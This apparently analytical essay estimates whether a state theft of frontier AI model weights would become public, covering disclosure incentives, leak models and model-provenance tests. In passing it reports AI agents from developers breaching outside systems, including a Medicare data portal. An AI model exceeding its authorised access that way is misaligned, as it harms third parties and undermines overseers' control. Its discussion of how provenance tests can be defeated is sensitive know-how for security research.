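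A developer has a stronger reason to disclose a theft when the intruder has taken customers' data, because customers may need to protect themselves and their contracts may entitle them to a warning. The theft of weights alone exposes no customer's files, so a business that uses Claude or ChatGPT could carry on as before and might never ask whether a theft had occurred.

A company that stays silent about a theft also has to consider the consequences if somebody exposes it. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came out. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, and estimated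 that managers disclose when investors already believe there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose 0.7% of its value ($10.5 billion) if it disclosed a theft, and 3.6% ($54 billion) if it hid the same theft and was exposed. Silence would then cost less on average if the chance of exposure was below 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). But the withheld attacks were probably worse to begin with, so disclosing one of them would have cost more than 0.7%. If disclosure cost 1.8%, silence would cost less on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%. A company that had lost its weights to a careful spy could easily believe its chance of exposure was that low.

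The study's estimate of withholding also includes only withheld attacks that somebody eventually revealed, so it leaves out any that stayed secret. And it covers listed companies, which had more legal reason to disclose than OpenAI or Anthropic had before November 2026.

Private companies also worry about investors. EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors had shown less interest than it expected in a larger round. Any company in that position would have an unusually strong financial reason not to announce a theft, though this is not evidence that OpenAI is hiding anything.

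A developer might also stay silent because rivals could tell customers that their own models were more secure. Admitting a theft might lead the government to impose stricter controls on the company's models. Silence can also be the responsible choice during an investigation. The security team may not know whether the intruder has left, and an announcement would warn the intruder, who could then destroy evidence or switch to another way in. The FBI might ask the company to wait for the same reason. None of these reasons lasts forever, but after six months of silence the company would have to explain the delay as well as the theft.

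Some developers would have a political reason to disclose a theft. Anthropic supports strict controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese theft of its weights would help its case for them. But admitting that a spy took the company's most valuable file would be much more embarrassing than complaining about distillation.

### Why a government might keep the secret

If a developer tells the FBI or the NSA, officials must decide whether to make the theft public. They may have identified the thief by spying on the thief's networks, and a public accusation could reveal how they did it. They may want to watch where the weights go and who uses them. Every other intelligence service would also learn from an announcement that the developer's defences could be beaten, perhaps before the developer had repaired them. Officials who want to avoid a confrontation can also keep a rival's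 operation secret, as the US government did when Soviet pilots fought in the Korean War.

Governments have reasons to make a theft public. An accusation can justify sanctions, rally allies, or warn other companies that use the same vulnerable product. The US government is willing to make accusations about AI, as it did over distillation in September 2026. But the evidence for distillation came largely from commercial accounts, so publishing it put no spy at risk, and the warning was useful to many companies. After a theft of weights from one frontier developer, officials could warn the few others in private.

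Governments that do make a theft public can take years to do so. The 2014 American indictment of the Chinese officers described hacking that had begun as early as 2006. If a theft of weights in 2025 took as long to disclose, it would not become public until the 2030s. The absence of an official accusation is therefore weak evidence that no theft has occurred, even if American officials would know about one.

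### What companies have done

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that the attackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Later press reports put the total number of targets at around 34. Adobe disclosed an attack the same day as Google, and a few others, such as Juniper Networks and Rackspace, acknowledged being targets soon afterwards, but most did not. The four companies named here are about 12% of 34.

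Google had an unusual reason to go public. The hackers had also tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and Google used the announcement to say that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. In 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the hackers had also reached a database of US surveillance orders, which Google had not mentioned. A developer could similarly keep a theft of weights out of the public record by admitting only to the intrusion.

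A hacker stole details from OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, but the public did not learn of the theft until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. According to the newspaper, executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

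The theft of messages from OpenAI is the best single precedent, because a frontier developer knew of a theft and chose not to make it public. It is an imperfect precedent because losing weights would be far more serious than losing messages, and OpenAI might have gone to the FBI if it had suspected a state. But its reason for not telling the public, that no customer files were taken, would apply equally to a theft of weights.

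In a more recent case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may have known in June and kept quiet, or it may have discovered the breach later, since developers found several of their agents' intrusions that year long after they happened.

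Other disclosures in 2026 are more encouraging. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in within two days of discovering it. Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions by its own models, although it could probably have kept at least some of them secret. It also acknowledged the lapse in monitoring on its contractor platforms. It had publicly blamed a Chinese state-supported group for misusing Claude in 2025, so it is willing to name a state.

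These companies are prepared to publish embarrassing facts, which should raise *r*. But most of these incidents had outside victims who might have spoken first, as Hugging Face did five days before OpenAI. They also concerned the behaviour of AI models, and safety-minded developers want a reputation for candour on that subject. A theft of weights has no outside victim in the same sense, could reduce the company's value more, and is much more likely to bring a government request for secrecy. The 2026 disclosures are therefore a reason to expect more openness than in 2023, but not to expect that a developer would usually announce a theft by a state.

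### An estimate

The public can learn of a detected theft from the company or from a government. Let *c* be the chance that the company tells the public, *t* the chance that it tells a government, and *u* the chance that a government that knows publishes. Then

r = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − t·u)

The figures below are judgments about a theft of weights by a state, for developers in different legal positions.

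| Developer | Company tells the public (*c*) | Company tells a government (*t*) | Government publishes (*u*) | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, before 2026 | 12% | 70% | 12% | 19% |
| Private, from 2027 | 15% | 80% | 12% | 23% |
| Listed, under the SEC's rule | 30% | 85% | 12% | 37% |

The 12% chance that a private company would disclose a theft itself falls between what OpenAI's silence in 2023 and its greater openness in 2026 would suggest, and happens to match the rough share of companies that spoke up in 2010. The figure for listed companies is much higher because the law requires publication. It is still well below one half because a company can call the theft immaterial, describe it vaguely or obtain a delay. The chance that a government publishes is the same in every row because none of the laws requires officials to announce a theft.

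Duties to report to regulators add very little to *r*. If a private developer before 2026 had been certain to tell a government about a theft, *r* would have risen only from 19% to 23%. The incident reports in Anthropic's proposal would therefore have a modest effect on public knowledge even if every developer complied, though the proposal's risk reports might add to that effect.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private for nearly all of the period since 2023, while the SEC's rule has covered Google since December 2023. If all three were equally likely to discover a theft, the average would be about 25%. A reasonable range for *r* over the period so far is 10 to 45%. The low end assumes that companies would behave as OpenAI did in 2023 and that officials would almost always prefer secrecy. The high end assumes that the openness of 2026 would extend to a stolen model.

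A theft that a developer discovers from 2027 on has about a 35% chance of being made public, with a fair range of 15 to 60%. Nearly all of the increase comes from Anthropic's listing, and a listing by OpenAI would raise the estimate slightly. The state laws add little because a theft that injures nobody does not trigger them.

For thefts discovered in the last few months, the probability that they are already public is lower than either central estimate, because disclosure takes time. If Google had discovered a theft in November 2026 and the Attorney General had approved every delay, the company could lawfully stay silent until March 2027.

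## Whether the theft would leak or be exposed by others

A theft can become public even if the state behind it, the developer and any officials the developer told all keep quiet. An engineer may talk to a reporter, or a contractor may publish the spy agency's files. The quantity *l* is the chance that a theft nobody has announced would still be publicly known by now. It depends above all on how many people know about the theft and whom they work for. If the developer never noticed the theft, nearly everyone who knows about it works for the thief.

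### Who could expose a theft

The developer's employees can expose a theft only if the developer has noticed it. They also need to know that the intruder copied the weights, not just that someone broke in. A company can confine that knowledge to a few investigators, lawyers and executives, who may have signed confidentiality agreements and own shares that would lose value if the theft became public.

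Still, people in the technology industry tend to sympathise with leakers. *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a 2015 Just Security essay, compares attitudes to Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked a large collection of NSA files in 2013. None of the many intelligence staff its author met called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a major Silicon Valley company said more than 90% of employees there would. OpenAI's staff heard in April 2023 that internal messages had been stolen, and *The New York Times* reported the theft 15 months later. A theft of weights would be much bigger news, but a company would probably tell far fewer people about it.

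Journalists need a source who knows about the theft directly, and usually a second one to confirm it. They may also hold a story back when officials say publishing it would harm national security. *The New York Times* had its story about warrantless wiretapping before the 2004 election but did not publish it until December 2005. Just Security points out that editors have less power to keep a secret now, because a leaker can put files online without them.

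For the theft to become known from the thief's side, an intelligence officer would have to defect or leak. Intelligence services vet their staff and punish leaks severely. They also tell people only what their jobs require, so a defector might know that colleagues had broken into an American company but not what they took. A defector would talk first to a foreign intelligence service, which might keep the theft secret. Defections do occasionally expose thefts, as in 1945, when a defector helped to reveal Soviet atomic spying.

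Leaked files can reveal an operation even if none of its participants talk, but they have to come from the service that carried it out and cover the years when it happened. Such leaks also happen outside democracies. In 2024 somebody posted internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government agencies.

A security firm helping another victim of the same hackers might discover a theft, but only if it found the stolen weights, or a record of them, on a server the hackers used. Its contract with that victim might forbid it to publish the finding, and it would probably tell the developer or the government first.

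Allied governments may learn of a theft by spying on the thief, but they have much the same reasons for silence as the American government. Prosecutors need a suspect and evidence they can show in court. Most prosecutions for stealing trade secrets begin with a complaint from the victim, so they are already counted in the chance of disclosure (*r*) estimated earlier. A prosecution adds to *l* only if investigators discover the theft some other way, for instance while searching a suspect's computer for something else.

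### How long three secrets lasted

| Secret | Began | Became public | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and West German ownership of Crypto AG | June 1970 | February 2020 | Nearly 50 years | Reporters obtained the agencies' own histories |
| British intrusion at Belgacom | January 2011 | September 2013 | 32 months | Belgacom found the malware, and the Snowden files identified Britain |
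| Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files | May 2022 | March 2024 | 22 months | Google searched its records, and prosecutors charged Ding |

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA, according to *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020). The owners' identity stayed hidden from the company's employees, who soon numbered more than 250, according to Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring. A salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 did not know that the equipment he sold was rigged.

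The secret did leak in part. Documents released in the 1970s linked the company's founder to an NSA pioneer, careless remarks by President Reagan and other officials alerted some of the targets, and the salesman's arrest caused a burst of publicity. Several European intelligence services also knew. Miller writes that Swiss officials must have known for decades, but they stepped in only when they learned that reporters were about to publish. Despite these leaks, the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

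Counting the publicity of 1992 as exposure would put the delay at 22 years instead of nearly 50. But suspicion is not public knowledge. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) counts a conspiracy as exposed only if a reputable news source has affirmed that it exists. By that standard, Marc Andreessen's assumption that China had fully penetrated the American AI labs does not make a theft publicly known, even if it later turns out to be correct.

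Belgacom was Belgium's largest telecommunications company. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, got into the most sensitive parts of its network in stages during 2011. Belgacom's staff noticed a faulty email server in the summer of 2012 and took it for a routine problem. They found the malware in June 2013, according to The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018). The company announced the intrusion on 16 September, and four days later *Der Spiegel* published Snowden documents that identified GCHQ as the attacker, according to the European digital rights group EDRi (2013).

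Without Snowden, the public might have known about the intrusion but not about Britain's role. The police traced the hackers' servers to fictitious customers, one of them registered at the address of a German theatre. Some payments came from prepaid cards bought anonymously in Britain, which suggested British involvement but proved little. Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to help, and prosecutors feared a diplomatic dispute. The investigators could not fully decrypt the files that the malware had collected, so they never established exactly what GCHQ had taken. If an AI developer announced a similar intrusion, the announcement would not establish that anyone had stolen weights.

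Five people close to the Belgian investigation described it to reporters despite having signed confidentiality agreements, but their account did not appear until 2018, more than four years after the investigation began.

Ding was a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. According to the 2024 indictment, Google noticed him uploading more files in December 2023, and he told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work. Later that month the company learned that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It searched his past activity only after that, and found the earlier copying.

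A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026, nearly two years after the indictment. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Ding was an amateur who put the files in an account under his own name, yet he escaped notice for about a year and a half. A professional spy would probably have avoided both the account and the investor event.

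Like Mandiant's figures for hidden intruders, the table leaves out every case that nobody has exposed yet, so it understates how long secrets last. If the Crypto AG histories had stayed in the archives, the table's longest delay would be 32 months.

### Thefts that would come out too late

Even if every theft came out in the end, many recent ones would still be secret. Suppose that the delay before exposure averages *τ* years and that the chance of exposure is the same each year (an exponential distribution). A theft that happened *u* years ago is then public with probability 1 − e^(−u/τ). If thefts were spread evenly over the last *T* years, averaging this probability over them gives

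share already exposed = 1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

The period from the start of 2023 to early December 2026 is close to four years, so *T* is 4. With an average delay of five years, τ/T is 1.25 and e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, which makes the share about 31%.

But thefts probably weren't spread evenly over the years, because the incentive to steal has grown. The last column of the table distributes them in proportion to the earlier central estimates of serious attempts per year, which puts half of them in 2026.

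| Average delay (*τ*) | Already exposed, if thefts were spread evenly | Already exposed, if half were in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 57% | 41% |
| 5 years | 31% | 21% |
| 10 years | 18% | 12% |
| 50 years | 4% | 3% |

The same calculation shows how misleading known cases can be. If the delay averages ten years and thefts are spread evenly over four years, the thefts already known would have taken only about 1.2 years on average to come out. A researcher who relied on them would think that thefts come out about eight times faster than they do.

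Just Security's essay argues that delays are now shorter than in the Cold War, and that secrets which might once have lasted 25 years often come out within a few years or even months. Agencies depend on contractors who feel little loyalty to them, some of whom name classified programmes on LinkedIn. Amateurs can also piece together an operation from public data, as they have done with spy satellites. This is a fair description of American intelligence after Snowden, but it applies less well to a Chinese or Russian service, whose employees have no free press at home and face much harsher treatment if they talk. It is better evidence about leaks from an American developer that has discovered a theft.

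### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how quickly a secret leaks. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have required too many people to stay secret. Let *N* be the number of people who know and *p* the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If *N* stays constant, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

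L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Snowden exposed the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. Unreliable forensic work at the FBI lasted six years and involved an estimated 500 people, which gives a *p* of 245 in a million, about 60 times higher than the other two.

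The table applies his lowest and highest figures to a theft of weights. A thousand people is the size of the largest operations in RAND's top class of attackers, though many of those people might not know what the operation was for.

| People who know | Chance of a leak within four years, lowest *p* | Chance of a leak within four years, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 9% |
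| 1,000 | 1.6% | 58% |

Grimes's model therefore counts against the claim that NASA's 411,000 workers faked the moon landing, but it gives little reason to expect a leak from a small team of spies. At his lowest *p*, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. Ross argues more generally that people's tendency to let secrets slip can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else.

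But the estimates of *p* are very weak. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls Grimes's figures for how many people were involved guesswork and notes that Grimes included no group of 10 or 20. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that a sample of exposed secrets can't show how often secrets stay hidden, that professional secret-keepers differ from other people, and that even a real confession may not convince anyone.

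Using only exposed cases makes *p* too high, as Grimes concedes is possible, but counting everybody at the NSA makes it too low. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same method would give a *p* 100 times higher, and a team of 100 would have a 15% chance of a leak within four years. Grimes chose the lowest figure to be generous to the conspiracy theorists he was arguing against. That choice isn't cautious here, because it may understate how hard it is for spies to keep a theft secret.

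Robbins also found a mathematical error in the 2016 model. As conspirators die, the chance that the secret has ever come out should level off, but in the model it falls. Grimes corrected this in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) by adding up the risk over time. The correction makes no difference if the number of conspirators stays the same.

Another flaw is that the result depends on the unit of time. Because φ can't exceed 1, the yearly version never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if a million people know. In 2016 Grimes calculated that drug companies with 714,000 staff could hide a cancer cure for 3.2 years before exposure became 95% likely. In 2021 he counted in weeks, used almost the same *p*, and calculated only 45 weeks for drug companies with about 887,000 staff. Most of the difference comes from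 the change of unit. For groups of 20 or 100 the unit makes almost no difference, so the main uncertainty for a theft of weights is still the value of *p*.

### An estimate

A theft that the developer noticed and hid is much more likely to leak than one it missed, so the two need separate estimates. With the earlier central figures (*d* of 30% and *r* of 25%), the developer would have noticed about 24% of unannounced thefts. The figures below are judgments of how likely such thefts are to be public by early December 2026.

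| Unannounced thefts | Share | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer noticed | 24% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The developer did not notice | 76% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| All (*l*) | 100% | 3% | 10% | 20% |

For thefts that the developer noticed, an average delay of five years before a theft became public would give a figure of about 30%, if thefts were spread evenly over time. This assumes a much longer delay than in the case of the messages stolen from OpenAI, because fewer people would know and the government would probably be involved. The high figure assumes that employees would be nearly as willing to talk as they were in the OpenAI case, and the low figure assumes that the company would limit the secret to a handful of people.

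If thefts were spread evenly over time, their average age would be two years. For thefts that the developer missed, a 4% chance of exposure within two years corresponds to an average delay of 50 years, roughly as long as the Crypto AG secret lasted. It is also close to the 5% that Grimes's highest *p* gives for a team of 100 over the same period. The high figure allows for another leak on the scale of Snowden's, or for a security firm finding the weights on a hacker's server.

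A reasonable range for *l* is therefore 3 to 20%, with a central estimate of 10%. About 70% of the central estimate comes from thefts that the developer noticed and kept quiet about, so better detection would make both leaks and official announcements more likely.

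## Whether a rival's sudden progress would give the theft away

Even if everyone who knows about a theft keeps quiet, the thief's use of the model might expose it. A company that was many months behind could suddenly release a model as good as Anthropic's best, and outsiders might work out why. We define *g* as the chance that a rival's products or progress would have revealed a theft by now.

### What outsiders could examine

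If a company served a stolen model to the public, anyone could ask it questions and compare its answers with the original's. If the company instead built the model into another product, such as a coding assistant, outsiders could still collect its answers, though the product's instructions and filters might change them.

The evidence is much weaker if the thief uses the stolen model only to train other models, since these have their own weights and distillation could explain any resemblance to the original. If a government runs the model only on its own computers, outsiders cannot test it. The government's hackers may become more capable, but hackers also improve with practice and with models that anyone can download. A careful state would choose one of these less visible uses.

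### Comparing weights

The most reliable way to trace a model's origin is to compare its weights with those of the suspected original. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares the two models' embeddings, tables that hold a row of numbers for each token. Training begins from random numbers, so the columns of two separately trained models are unrelated. Further training changes the numbers but largely preserves the arrangement of the columns, so even a heavily retrained copy lines up with its original.

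The test finds the rotation that best aligns the two tables and measures how close it is to a simple reordering of the columns. Let *n* be the number of columns and *T* the resulting score, which equals *n* for a perfect match. The chance that two unrelated models would match this well is roughly at most

p = n! · e^(−T²/2)

The factorial allows for the number of possible orderings, from which the test picks the best.

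Zhang and Goldstein tried to disguise a small Qwen model by replacing its embeddings with new ones trained for a different way of splitting text into tokens. The model has 896 columns, so *T* has to exceed about 102 before *p* drops below 1. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, *T* was 94.5, so the disguise still worked. After 3.3 billion, *T* was 179.6 and *p* was about 10^−4750, because the rest of the model had pushed the new embeddings back into the old arrangement. Random noise also failed as a disguise. Noise as large as the embeddings cut another small model's score on a four-option exam from 50% to 27%, close to guessing, but *T* stayed above 99% of its maximum.

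The test made no errors on a public benchmark, although the researchers warn that some combinations of disguises might defeat it. It can also be used to distinguish copying from distillation. In a control experiment, models matched if they had started from the same random numbers, but not if they shared only their training data. A retrained copy of Claude should therefore match Claude's weights, while a model distilled from Claude should not.

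However, the tester needs both sets of weights. Chinese companies often publish theirs. Moonshot AI, for example, planned to release its Kimi K3 model for download on 27 July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Anthropic or OpenAI could privately compare such a model with its own. Neither has announced a match. If they have looked, this is modest evidence that no published Chinese model is a retrained copy of theirs. Outsiders can't check because they don't have the closed weights.

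Outsiders have the same problem when somebody claims to have leaked a model. In 2026 an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, posted *numbat*, supposedly part of an unfinished Anthropic model. The evidence given on the page is that the files are consistent with one another and that the codename had appeared in the leaked Claude Code source. A forger who had read that source could have made consistent files and copied the codename. The upload does not count as a publicly known theft, since nobody has publicly shown that the files are genuine and nothing connects them to a state.

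### Comparing answers

A tester who can't get a suspect model's weights can compare its answers with the original model's. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for shared mistakes on multiple-choice exam questions, as a teacher who suspects copying might. Their method picks 40 questions on which the original model confidently gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, favouring mistakes that an unrelated model seldom makes. In one example, a related model gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

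The researchers tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the unrelated pairs, the method caught 87.8% of the related ones. They also tested 1,260 pairs that included models with changed instructions or access to documents, as a product might have. The method caught 93.5% of the related pairs in this set, again with 1% false alarms.

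Even so, a positive result would be weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspicious models derive from stolen weights. The test would flag about 18 of those 20 and about 10 of the 980 innocent models, so only about 64% of the flagged models would derive from stolen weights. The related models in the study included distilled ones, so a match would not by itself prove that someone had copied the weights. Zhang and Goldstein also point out that models with no common origin can give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

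Error rates also depend heavily on test conditions. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reran an older answer-comparison test on 176 models and detected 146 of 160 derived pairs, with one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. In the *Stemma* experiments, the same older test detected only 19% of related pairs. Question format probably explains much of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues sent every model plain text without chat formatting, the older test ranked the pairs slightly better than their own method. An outsider testing a commercial product can't choose the format in which the model receives questions.

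*Stemma* tested only models far smaller than a frontier model and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Its questions came from a public set, so a thief could retrain a stolen model to answer them differently.

### Planted triggers

A developer can also prepare for theft by training a secret response into its model, as Banerjee suggested. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives the example of a model that has memorised a random string of digits. An unrelated model has almost no chance of producing the string, so a correct answer would be very strong evidence that a rival's model derives from the developer's. But the developer must train the string in before the theft, and further training may erase it.

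The same paper proposes a test that needs no preparation. Developers shuffle their training data, and examples used late in training leave stronger traces in a model than those used early. If a suspect model shows stronger traces of the late examples than of the early ones, it is unlikely to have been developed independently. The test can strictly limit false alarms, but the tester needs the developer's record of the training order.

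| Test | What the tester needs from the original | What the tester needs from the suspect | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Its weights | Its weights | The owner keeps the weights secret |
| Comparing answers | Its output probabilities, in Stemma's case | Answers to chosen questions | The owner blocks access or retrains the answers |
| Planted trigger | A trigger planted before the theft | An answer to the trigger | The owner trains it away |
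| Training order | Records of the order | Generated text or access to the model | The developer has no records, or the suspect produces no public text |

Every test requires something from the suspect, so none of them works on a model that a spy agency runs behind its own walls.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known public dispute about a Chinese model's origin shows that such cases are hard to settle even when both models are open. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which alleged that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group suspected "upcycling", which means expanding a finished model into a larger one and training it further.

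Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. They used the pattern across layers as a profile of each model. Pangu's profile had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's, whereas most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Twelve models are a small sample for judging how unusual 0.927 is, and some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. But the method correctly linked several models with a documented common origin, including one made by upcycling. The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese business site TMTPost.

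Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had developed Pangu independently on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on other companies' open-source work, and said it had followed the licences (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Reusing open-source code would explain the copyright notice but not the correlation.

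Zhang and Goldstein later found that the type of test HonestAGI used was 99.6% accurate on their benchmark, but they still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". The correlation is serious evidence for HonestAGI's claim, though there is no agreed public finding.

The accusation came within four days because anybody could download both models. If Huawei had instead used a closed American model, HonestAGI would have had nothing to compare Pangu with, and if Pangu had also been kept secret, no outsider would have known to investigate.

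### Other explanations for a jump

Without access to the weights, outsiders would have to judge from how quickly a rival improved. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good example of a sudden jump. According to Axios, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding as soon as it was released on 16 July 2026. In May, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* had reported a much larger gap for another leading Chinese model, based on an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

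The jump looked smaller on closer inspection. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the leading American models at hacking tasks. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind them overall, and probably six, and called it "somewhat distilled".

The US government also attributes K3 to distillation. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. They also named DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the advisory, the companies evaded regional restrictions through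 resellers known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still don't fit. This doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models DeepSeek used to train which.

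China rejects the accusation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that the country's AI came from technological self-reliance and told Washington to stop its smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that she did not address the claims about individual companies, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have rebutted them. When American officials accused Moonshot over K3 earlier in the year, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

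Published research can also speed up a company's progress. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in a public paper, so its competitors could try the same approach. Skill matters too, particularly for companies with little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. That gap makes rapid progress by either company surprising, but it also gives their engineers a strong reason to find methods that need less computing power.

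A jump is therefore weak evidence of theft. Suppose Chinese companies would produce a jump like K3 in 50% of years without stolen weights and in 70% of years with them. Someone who thought there was a 4% chance that the companies had stolen weights should raise that estimate only to about 5.5% after seeing the jump.

### Whether China's lag shows that it lacks the weights

People also draw the opposite conclusion, that China does not have the weights of the best American models. If it did, they argue, its companies would not be months behind and would not need to distil.

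Most estimates put the current gap at about four to nine months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI's index of general ability. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

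The argument has some force for the companies' public products. A company with its own copy of Claude could query it without limit and record the probability of every possible next word, which is more useful for training a new model than finished answers are. It would then have much less reason to buy access through resellers, though it might still do so to learn from GPT and Gemini or to have a cover story for its progress.

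Chinese products' lag behind the frontier is less informative about theft than their reliance on distillation. A stolen model becomes outdated like any other, so a copy taken in early 2025 would be far behind the frontier by now. Disguising a stolen model also takes time. A company that spent six months retraining one before releasing it would be about six months behind, as Chinese products already are.

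Neither observation reveals much about the Chinese state. An intelligence service might use the weights only for its own operations and never tell DeepSeek or Moonshot about them, because telling more people would raise the risk of a leak. Epoch AI and CAISI can test the models that companies release, but they could not test a model kept inside the Ministry of State Security. Even if the service did share the weights, China's shortage of advanced chips might keep the companies from serving the model to millions of customers.

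Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state has a frontier model's weights, and a 20% chance that it would share them with companies if it did. The chance that the companies have them is then 4%. Suppose also that the chance of seeing the current lag and distillation is 90% if the companies don't have the weights and 30% if they do. This evidence then reduces the chance that the companies have the weights from 4% to about 1.4%, but the chance that the state has them only from 20% to about 18%.

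### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union's first atomic test, on 29 August 1949, is the classic case of a rival catching up with the help of spies. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one.

Five days after the test, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust. Chemists could tell from the dust that it came from a plutonium bomb, not a reactor accident, and roughly when the bomb had exploded. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

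The dust could not show who had designed the bomb. Soviet physicists were good enough to have designed one themselves, and the United States had published a general account of its own project in 1945. In fact the device closely followed the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had described to Soviet intelligence that year. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In 1951 its scientists tested a lighter and considerably more powerful bomb of their own design.

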